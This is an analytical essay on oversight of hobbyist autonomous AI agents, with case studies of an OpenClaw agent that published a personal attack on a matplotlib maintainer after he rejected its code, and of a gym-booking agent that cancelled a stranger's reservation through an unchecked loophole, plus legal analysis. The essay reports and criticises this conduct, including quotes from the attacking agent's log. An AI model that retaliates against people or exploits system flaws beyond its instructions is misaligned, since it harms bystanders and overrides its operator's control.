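# Governing Hobbyist Experiments with Autonomous AI Agents

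## What hobbyist agents are and where oversight could apply

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions toward a goal as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers. Private individuals also run them, on a home computer or a cheap rented server, to sort email, post on social media or see what happens. The person who sets up and runs an agent is its operator, whether or not they watch it. Hobbyist operators work outside any institution. Nobody approves the experiment beforehand and no security team is on call if it goes wrong, yet the agent can run programs, publish text and write to strangers. Governing these experiments means deciding what oversight fits a private person with a cheap and powerful tool, and who could provide it.

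### How a hobbyist agent works

The model at the centre of an agent can only take in and produce text, so a surrounding program carries out its actions. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as running a command or sending an email. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in the details. The program then carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, contrasts a chatbot that helps to draft an office email with an agent that can take in a coworker's message, work out what the user would probably want to answer, and send the reply.

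The surrounding program is an agent framework, which AI companies also call a harness. Most hobbyists pay a company, called a model provider, to run the model for them. The provider sells access through an API, a metered interface that lets programs use the model without a person typing.

OpenClaw, a free and open-source framework, made running autonomous agents a mass hobby. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes its core as a "Gateway", a process on the operator's own machine that connects the model to 15 or more messaging services, including WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw stores its data on that machine and puts no central server between operator and agent, but every call to a provider's model sends the provider the text the model will process. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent can read, write and edit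 files and execute commands by default, though the operator can restrict this.

The model retains nothing between calls, so its memory consists of files that the framework resends. Several of these are plain text files in the agent's working folder. One holds operating instructions, another describes the user, and a third, SOUL.md, sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw copies them all into the model's prompt at the start of each session. Because the files are in its working folder, an agent with the ordinary writing tool can change them, including its own boundaries, unless the operator prevents it. Operators extend the agent with "skills", instruction files that other users write and share. The public registry held more than 5,700 skills by February 2026.

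A scheduler called the "heartbeat" makes the agent act when nobody is talking to it. Every 30 minutes by default, it starts a new turn of the loop and sends the model a standing prompt to read the checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. (The default is an hour for people who log in with an Anthropic account, such as a flat-rate subscription, instead of an API key.) OpenClaw's documentation gives the default destination for the result of a heartbeat as "none", so the agent does whatever the checklist calls for without messaging its operator about it. At the 30-minute default, an agent can act 48 times a day, and its operator has to check the transcript saved on disk to find out what it did.

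An agent's checklist can include instructions from someone other than the person running it. OpenClaw agents connect to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, through a skill. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that this skill has the agent add a line to its own checklist, which makes it fetch a file from Moltbook's server every half hour and carry out the instructions step by step. Anyone who can edit that file can change what thousands of agents do on other people's computers.

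*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable model to ask before every step, or let a weak program run unsupervised. The essay sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. The essay calls this user an "operator", a much narrower sense of the word than usual. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for direction, then an approver who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the fifth level, the user is an observer who has activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

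An OpenClaw agent on its default heartbeat is near the top of this scale. It isn't quite at level five, because the operator can redirect it with a message at any time, but while asleep the operator is at most an observer. The essay proposes that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. That would suit companies better than hobbyists, because a new tool or environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it, and a hobbyist might add three skills in an evening.

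### What it costs to run one

An API charges by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. A heartbeat that carries the full conversation history sends the model about 100,000 tokens, by OpenClaw's estimate, and one that starts in a fresh session sends 2,000 to 5,000. Forty-eight heartbeats a day with full history therefore send 4.8 million tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to the company's model comparison page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The day's input costs $19.20. If each heartbeat also produces a 500-token reply, the output adds 48 cents, for a total of $19.68 a day, or about $590 a month.

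The same arithmetic for other models, with the price of the most expensive from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives these daily bills:

| Model | Full history (100,000 tokens per wake-up) | Fresh session (5,000 tokens per wake-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $39.36 | $2.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $19.68 | $1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $9.84 | $0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.49 | $0.04 |

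These bills are for an agent that wakes and finds nothing to do. When it does find work, every pass through the loop sends the accumulated text again, so a wake-up with ten tool calls can cost ten times as much or more. Haiku prompts of more than 100,000 tokens also cost five times the base rate, which would raise the 49 cents to about $2.46. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-6 Luna, has the same base price and keeps it up to 272,000 tokens.

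Caching can lower this cost. The provider keeps the repeated part of a prompt ready and charges less for reading it again. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports a cached rate of 20 cents per million tokens for Opus 5.5. At that rate, a perfectly cached history would reduce the day's $19.20 to 96 cents, plus the cost of filling the cache. Anthropic sells caches that last five minutes or an hour, and only the hour-long cache lasts from one half-hourly wake-up to the next.

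The range of costs matters more for governance than any single figure. Most people would notice a bill of $590 a month, so the expense itself restrains use. That restraint is absent for an agent that costs four cents a day, and one person could run a hundred of them for less than $4 a day.

### From Auto-GPT to Dots

Hobbyists began running language models in loops in the spring of 2023, when the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4 set itself subtasks and work through them. Within days an anonymous user gave a copy the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a model that the New Zealander Andy Ayrey had set up with its own X account, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its posts helped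 drive up the price of a cryptocurrency that a stranger had created. OpenClaw started in November 2025 as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger to connect WhatsApp to a model. According to Weidener and colleagues, it was first called ClawdBot, then Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. It was renamed OpenClaw on January 30, 2026, and within weeks more than 179,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it.

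By the autumn of 2026, large companies were selling similar agents ready-made. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine that also holds the user's data, and that a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists built-in safeguards, access permissions and approval of actions among the controls. Each Dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the announcement's Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus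 users worldwide*). American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a wallet inside ChatGPT.

A Dot and an OpenClaw agent may do the same errands, but OpenAI runs the Dot's framework, model and machine, so one company could see it misbehave and switch it off. An OpenClaw agent's framework comes from a software project, its model comes from a provider the operator chooses, and it often runs on a small computer at home.

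### What an institution supplies

When a university or company runs agents, someone normally reviews the plan, security staff limit what the software can reach, and employees get some training. If something goes wrong, insurance normally covers part of the damage, and an injured outsider can sue an organisation that has an address and assets. Vendors design products for such organisations. OpenAI's workplace agent lets administrators centrally control who has access, which tools the agent may connect to and which actions it may take. It also lets them oversee conversations and actions in bulk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

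Hobbyists have no reviewer or security staff, and they learn from whatever tutorials they find. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* is a good one. It promises to cover "the security threats most tutorials bury in a footnote", which suggests that most others give security little attention. Few hobbyists are likely to have insurance written with agents in mind. They can be sued like anyone else, but they may be hard to find and unable to pay.

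Agents used by institutions can also put people at risk. In February 2026 a fire alarm went off at the software company JetBrains, and an AI assistant in the staff chat said that it was a scheduled test and nobody needed to leave. The alarm was real, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready*. Unlike a hobbyist working alone, though, JetBrains had other staff in the same chat and was responsible for the building as their employer.

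### Whom the agent can hurt

Many of the early accidents affected the people who had installed the software. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw while snowed in at the end of January 2026 and used it for a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, he told Bloomberg Law (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). A few weeks later, an executive at Meta asked her agent to help clean up her inbox and told it to "confirm before acting", but it deleted hundreds of emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. On the autonomy essay's scale, she had asked for a level four agent and got a level five one. She was not new to the industry, which suggests that such accidents also happen to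 experienced people.

Losses of this kind give little reason for outside control, because the operator chose the risk, bears the consequences and has a strong incentive to be more careful next time. The case for control is stronger with Boyd's random contacts, who had agreed to nothing. A stranger affected by an agent doesn't know its instructions, can't read its transcripts, and may not realise that an agent is involved.

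Agents can also damage things that people share, such as forums, comment sections and the spare time of volunteers who answer questions. No single message does enough harm for anyone to complain about, but an agent can send thousands. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 131,657 posts with a spam flag in 40 days, a tenth of the total, and at the peak agents created nearly 149,000 posts in a day. Few people lost anything, since Moltbook exists for agents to post on, but on a forum for people, moderators would have to deal with the same volume.

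### Where control could apply

Suppose an OpenClaw agent posts an abusive comment on such a forum at three in the morning. If we trace that action outward from the machine, we find six parties who could have done something about it.

The operator wrote the instructions, holds the passwords and can shut the agent down, but is in bed at that hour. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit, develops the framework, according to OpenClaw's project page. It chooses the defaults, including running the agent every half hour and not messaging the operator, and could change them. New defaults would probably reach many people, since few users change every setting. But the agent's traffic doesn't pass through a foundation server, so the foundation can't monitor a particular copy or switch it off. Anyone may also alter the open-source code.

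The model provider sees far more. The framework had to send it the agent's instructions and recent history to produce the comment, and does so again at every wake-up. By default, Anthropic keeps the traffic of its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. A provider can build refusals into the model, suspend the account or ask who the customer is. But it often can't tell from the text it receives whether the operator has permission to do what the text describes. OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, so an operator cut off by one company can switch to another by editing a line of configuration. It also works with open-weight models on the operator's own hardware, in which case no outside provider is involved.

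If the agent runs on a rented server, the computing host knows who pays for the machine and can shut it down, but normally has no reason to check what it is doing. The operator of the website where the agent posts can see the comment and delete it, block the account or limit how often anyone posts, usually without knowing who is behind the account. Moltbook had unusually strong control because its agents took their checklist from a file on its server, which an ordinary forum doesn't have. After Moltbook redesigned that file at the start of March 2026, the daily number of posts fell by half. The last party, the state, sees almost nothing while the agent is acting, but it can put duties on the other five and make a provider or host name its customer afterwards.

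Three questions help compare these parties and judge any oversight scheme that relies on them. Who can see what the agent does, soon enough and clearly enough to recognise harm? Who can stop it, even when its operator isn't watching? And who answers for harm, meaning a person or company that the victim can find and that can pay or put things right? A party may be able to do one of these things but not another. For example, a forum can see and remove an abusive comment without knowing who is responsible for it, while the operator who should answer for the comment may not know it exists.

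In the case of the deleted inbox, the same woman was watching the agent, was close enough to run to the off-switch, and owned the emails. If the agent had been working through a stranger's messages, the stranger would have had no way of knowing which computer it was running on.

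## The agent that attacked an open-source maintainer, February 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes to accept, turned it down. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The main source for these events is Shambaugh's own series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), so the account comes mostly from the victim. He is fairly even-handed and sets out the evidence against his own interpretation.

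### The rejected code and the attack

According to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, the agent submitted a pull request on February 10. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or close. This one replaced an array function with a faster equivalent in three files. By the agent's own measurement, the change cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

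Shambaugh had found this speed-up himself. He had written it up, with the solution and the timings, as a "good first issue", a small task kept for people new to the project, and he says the write-up took longer than making the change would have. He wanted a newcomer to learn how contributing works, and he thought that effort would be wasted on an agent. Matplotlib also required a human in the loop for new code, so he closed the request. (The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.)

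The agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), records what it did next under the heading "Counterattack". In a block of commands labelled "Research the target", it used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. It found that the project had accepted at least seven of his performance improvements, including a 25% speed-up, and treated this as hypocrisy. Then it wrote the article, published it on its own website and posted the link under the closed pull request. The log lists "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned, and the first next step it lists is to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

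Shambaugh replied on the pull request that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for its conduct. He added that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, and that the right response to a closed request was to ask for an explanation.

The agent apologised in a post also dated February 11, but the attack stayed online. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the text of the apology, in which the agent calls its response "personal and unfair", accepts that maintainers set limits because of review burden, community goals and trust, and says it will ask for clarification next time. Nearly all of that is in Shambaugh's reply, so the apology may show little more than that his comment was in the agent's prompt when it wrote the post.

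### How the operator had set it up

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own files. The operator said they switched between models from several providers.

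The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to create and manage its own scheduled tasks for nearly everything (checking mentions, finding projects, submitting code, answering comments). They also told it to keep a blog about its work, which they could read instead of receiving messages.

The operator supervised the agent through its blog, which was public, so everyone else could read the attack on Shambaugh as soon as the operator could. The operator probably didn't think about this when choosing to supervise the agent that way.

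The operator's messages were five or ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", so the agent did sometimes bring decisions to its operator. On the scale of autonomy levels described earlier, the operator could have been an approver but chose to be a fairly inattentive observer. When the agent reported that people were unhappy about the article, the operator's only response, by their own account, was "you should act more professional".

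The agent kept running for six days after the attack, submitting code to other projects and blogging about its submissions. The operator has not explained why they let it continue. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post that borrows Shambaugh's title, Willison (2026) wrote on February 12 that it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying attention. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

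### A personality file with nothing much wrong with it

Rathbun's SOUL.md is a page of plain English, a good part of it about writing style: answer directly, be brief, be funny, swear when it fits. Shambaugh found in it none of the jailbreaks that people usually need to make a model misbehave, which are contrived prompts that get around its safety training with layers of role-play or strings of odd characters.

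A few lines in the file look worse in hindsight. It opens by telling the agent that it is important, and continues "Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to "call things out", to support free speech and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also tells the agent to try to work things out first and ask only when stuck. But the file also includes the instruction "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule".

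Most of these lines are individually reasonable for a coding assistant. A programmer may well want a tool that flags bad ideas and doesn't give way as soon as someone objects. The trouble came when the agent followed the same instructions in a dispute with a person who had the right to refuse its work. "Don't stand down" is useful advice when a calculation is correct, but the file makes no exception for a closed pull request, where the advice is terrible. The rule against being an asshole didn't help, since an agent that treats its attack as exposing prejudice has no obvious reason to apply the rule.

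Because the file is so ordinary, the easiest checks would miss it. A provider could scan prompts for known jailbreaks, or suspend customers who ask for harassment, and this file would pass both checks. Someone without malicious intent could also have written it. OpenClaw's default version already includes "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", and it invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. Many operators must have something close to Rathbun's version. Most of their agents presumably never attack anyone, but nobody could identify the dangerous ones by reading the files.

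A commenter on Shambaugh's post who was building a rival framework pointed out that the agent's personality file was its only safety layer. Such a file contains instructions that the model may not follow. If the framework had held every new blog post until a person approved it, the file's wording would have mattered much less.

### Did anyone tell it to attack?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives each a probability. These are his personal odds, with no formal calculation behind them.

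Shambaugh puts 75% on the agent having acted autonomously, meaning that the operator neither ordered nor approved the article. His best evidence is a record of the agent's GitHub activity, which he assembled using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts followed one another too fast for a person working by hand. The posts have the usual marks of machine-written prose and use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses curly ones. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

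Within that 75%, he leaves open who wrote the combative lines in the personality file. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest a person, but other lines read like a model's writing, and the agent could edit the file. It had also spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line appeared. The file includes an instruction to notify the user of any change, so if the agent added those lines, either it failed to mention them or the operator missed the message.

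Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or saw it happening and approved. The operator is anonymous and could have invented their whole account, including the personality file. They waited six days to speak and had an incentive to play down their part. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, which would give the operator a profit motive if they were responsible, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were behind it. Between denying that they ordered the attack and denying that they reviewed it, the operator also writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission as written, though they most likely left out a "not".

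The last 5% is for the possibility that a human posed as an agent and either wrote the article or had a chatbot write it. The evidence for this is that no agent was known to have done such a thing before, and that one early study estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The activity record is strong evidence against a human impostor, but much weaker evidence for deciding between the other two explanations. Shambaugh made this point in an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, noting that the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. A message like "write a post about this guy" takes a few seconds to type and would leave no trace in the style or timing of what the agent published. The operator's habit of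 sending very short messages makes this a bit easier to imagine.

Sceptics made this objection from the start. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that there was "no way of knowing" whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Since the activity record and the operator's statement came out, a person posing as an agent now seems less likely, but the doubt about the agent's autonomy remains. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent into it. A commenter under Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Another, under Shambaugh's post, thought the attack was too unlike the agent's usual tone and suspected that a person was role-playing through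 it.

The agent seems most likely to have acted unprompted, as Shambaugh says, but much of the evidence for this is the word of the operator, who has a reason to lie. The session transcript on the operator's machine would help a great deal in settling the question, but the public has seen only what the agent did on GitHub, and a transcript from an anonymous source might be forged. The model provider's logs would be better evidence, but no one knows which provider to ask.

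Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack changes little for everyone else, because harassment now takes little effort to produce and is hard to trace in either case. That is right for the victim but only partly right for choosing a remedy. Punishment may deter someone who orders an attack, but someone who never reads what their agent writes needs a reason to start reading, or software that makes them.

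### What the sandbox protected

The operator's virtual machine kept the agent away from their personal files, and the separate accounts kept a mistake from exposing their email or passwords. Both precautions are standard advice for running OpenClaw, and they protect against the kind of accident that emptied the Meta executive's inbox.

None of these precautions protected Shambaugh. A sandbox limits what a program can reach on the computer it runs on, but the agent carried out the attack through outside channels that the operator had deliberately opened. It needed a GitHub account to submit code and a website to report on its work. It used the GitHub account to research Shambaugh and post the link, and the website to publish the article. The separate accounts kept the agent out of the operator's private life, but they made Shambaugh's position worse because they had no visible connection to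 a real person.

Switching between models also meant that no provider had the full picture, as Shambaugh puts it. Whichever company's model wrote the article must have received his name and some of the research on him. But a critical blog post about a named programmer is a fairly normal request, and the company couldn't tell whether a person had made it or would read the post before publication. Information about the rejections, the complaints and the six days that followed may have gone to other companies.

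Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. One of his commenters doubted that this means much, because people would ask for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a "hit piece". The agent described the episode in roughly those terms in its log.

GitHub was better placed to intervene than any model provider. It hosted the pull request, the comments and the agent's website, so it could see everything the agent published, though not the instructions behind it. It could also have suspended the account. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. Matplotlib's maintainers closed the request and locked the discussion, but they had no control over an article on someone else's site.

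### An operator without a name

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown and the model as unidentified. Those gaps left Shambaugh without most of the usual remedies, since he had nobody to ask for a correction, report to an employer or provider, or sue, if he had a case. He got only a conditional apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

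The same week, Ars Technica covered the story in an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. One of its reporters, Benj Edwards, explained that he had been ill and rushing, and had presented ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog as a direct quote. The site retracted the article, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Shambaugh takes this as an example of accountability working. The reporter and the publication had names and reputations to protect, while Rathbun's operator had neither at stake.

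The attack had some effect. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally from people who had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. He was an unusually well-prepared target. He had recognised Rathbun as an agent before the article appeared, so he wasn't afraid that an obsessive stranger had written it. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He warned that the next thousand people won't be ready.

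Still, the operator's anonymity had some value. Shambaugh found clues to their location and demographic but did not share them because he didn't want a witch hunt. He had earlier invited the operator to contact him anonymously, and without that offer they might never have said anything. A crowd of angry strangers tends to punish people disproportionately and is a poor substitute for accountability. Shambaugh needed a way for someone with a legitimate complaint to reach the operator without letting everyone else reach them too. He has called for policy on identifying agents and tracing them to their operators, which platforms would have to enforce.

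### Rules that require a responsible person

Matplotlib already had a rule against Rathbun's code submission, and the rule kept the code out. Rathbun attacked Shambaugh for enforcing it. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists agents "directly interacting with the project" among unacceptable uses of AI, whether they open issues, submit code or comment. Contributors are responsible for whatever they submit, and the project asks them to disclose any use of AI when they open a pull request. It may ban offenders or report them to GitHub. On February 23, less than two weeks after the attack, a developer of the operating system NuttX called a vote on adopting matplotlib's policy word for word.

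Other projects have similar rules, though few of them mention this incident. NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents to submit code autonomously and requires a human to check and submit it, and SciPy's *AI Policy* has the same wording. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans contributions by agents altogether and gives maintainers a standard reply. AsyncAPI's *AI usage policy* treats whoever opens a pull request as the author of every line in it and doesn't accept the tool as an excuse. One small project, Amsterdam, did refer to the incident when it amended its code of conduct to require that participation be "human-directed and accountable", in a change titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*.

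Such rules are still far from universal. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found 118 AI policies for contributors in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined policies of this kind and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. While 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, only 48.8% require disclosure and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. These figures don't measure whether contributors comply.

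GitHub's response has focused on the number of contributions. In February it compared the flood of AI contributions to the "Eternal September" of 1993, when new users began to overwhelm the discussion network Usenet. According to IT Brief UK, GitHub has since let maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or switch them off. In May, GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* announced limits on how many pull requests a new or unknown user can make. These limits should help projects that receive too many pull requests, but Rathbun started the trouble at matplotlib with only one. Restricting pull requests to collaborators would have kept Rathbun out, but it would also have excluded the beginners for whom Shambaugh had written up the task.

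Enforcement also depends on recognising an agent. Rathbun was easy to recognise because its profile had a row of crab and shrimp emoji and a website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Other agents might not be labelled so clearly. In *AI/LLM discussion thread*, a June discussion among developers of mapping software, erentar2002 (2026) worried that outright bans would push people to use AI secretly, and observed that its output was getting harder to recognise. They preferred to make contributors declare AI use so that maintainers know which contributions to check closely.

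The value of a declaration, however, depends on the person making it. When an agent fills in the form and its operator has told it to act without asking, no human has read the policy, and the project cannot find out who is responsible. If the project bans the account, the operator can open another.

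## The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, and who is liable

Nobody could sue Rathbun's operator without first identifying them. On August 10, 2026, ABC News reported a case without that obstacle. A Melbourne man named Andrew had an OpenClaw agent booking gym classes for him, and it removed a stranger from a waitlist. Andrew blogged about it and later talked to reporters, so his case is a good test of how existing law would treat an operator whom a victim or prosecutor can find.

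### What happened at the gym

Andrew, who works in the AI business, wanted a place in a pilates class that was often full. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, dates the events to April. His agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and took instructions over WhatsApp. He had already used it for his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

The agent soon reported that it could book Andrew into classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, "and it actually went through", so Andrew was now third.

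Andrew told the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the system did check identity when somebody made a booking or joined a waitlist, so only the stranger could rejoin, and only at the back. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent apologised for making a live call when it could have done a dry run. Andrew then had it write to the software company about the flaw. This time it sent him the draft email for approval, whereas it had not asked him before cancelling the reservation.

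Much of this rests on Andrew's word. He has deleted his blog post without explaining why, and he declined a BBC interview. The software company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many people doubted the story, mostly because he sells AI products for a living. The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake, so the story is plausible enough, and the legal questions would be the same if he had made it up. But the story is weak evidence of how often agents do such things.

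Reports also disagree about the order of events, which matters for the law. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked to move up and the agent then cancelled the stranger's place. The ABC passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild* also puts his request first, but in that passage the agent describes the cancellation as part of testing what it could do. The Next Web interprets the ABC's account to mean that the agent cancelled the place before he asked for anything. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had brought this on himself, because he asked for first place when the system had no legitimate way of giving it to him. That criticism is much weaker if the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place when Andrew asked.

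### Can someone commit a computer crime by accident?

An Australian prosecutor would probably look first at section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* describes the Code's computer offences as technology-neutral, so they still apply when a person acts through an agent. The prosecutor must show that the person caused the access or modification, intended to cause it, and knew that it was unauthorised. Causation is the easiest of these to prove, because the Code only requires conduct that substantially contributes to the result. Section 477.2, which covers the more serious offence of modifying data so as to impair it, also requires knowledge that the modification is unauthorised.

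So neither offence can be committed purely by accident. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's note on intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models in July, warns that intention could be difficult to prove where a model acts of its own accord. Andrew asked about his place in a queue, and says he never meant to cancel anyone's reservation. His position would have been much weaker if he had asked a second time, because under the Code people intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and by then he knew how his agent moved people up a list. The same reasoning applies to the classes beyond the gym's limit. If he kept using that loophole after the agent had explained it, a prosecutor might have a better case over those bookings than over the stranger's cancelled reservation.

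Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) notes that section 478.1 could catch uninvited security testing, so calling the cancellation a test wouldn't help. A defence lawyer might do better to argue that the data wasn't "restricted", a term the Code reserves for data behind an access control system, because the booking system had no control on cancelling. The prosecutor would reply that the system did control bookings and waitlist entries, and a court would have to decide whether the missing control on cancelling left the data unrestricted.

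The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) leads to a similar result. Even its least demanding offence of damaging a computer requires intentional access without authorisation, though not intent to do damage. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, applies this requirement to agents. A user who tells an agent to hack is as guilty as one who hacks with any other tool. When an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated, intent becomes much harder to prove. The difficult case is a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking ability, where the firm thinks courts may have to consider whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation.

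Andrew's waitlist request looks like that difficult case, provided he made it before the cancellation. But convicting him for what he should have foreseen would stretch the statute, because that is a test for negligence, and the CFAA's criminal offences depend on what a person actually knew or intended.

American courts make an exception for wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that it requires believing a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Andrew read his agent's messages and objected to them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, looks worse on the second requirement, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that they suspected something. This gives operators a slightly perverse incentive not to read their agents' messages, since reading them provides the knowledge that could convict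 an operator who carries on. An operator who reads nothing is fairly safe unless someone can show why they avoided reading.

When Alston & Bird wrote in July, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the CFAA for an agent's autonomous hacking, though a White House order in June had told prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled intrusions. The closest civil case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon with customers' own passwords. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, largely because the access allegedly continued after Amazon had expressly forbidden it. The court's injunction is on hold during an appeal. A hobbyist could conclude from this case that an operator can't claim ignorance once a website has told them to keep their agent out.

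The displaced gym-goer couldn't have used the CFAA's civil claim in any case. It usually requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

### What care would have been reasonable

The law professor Jeannie Paterson, whose view appears in AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*, argues that whoever deploys an agent can be responsible for harm they never intended, as long as it was foreseeable. In Victoria, where Andrew lives, the Wrongs Act 1958 also requires for negligence that the risk was not insignificant and that a reasonable person would have taken precautions. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was, how much trouble the precautions would have been, and how useful the activity was.

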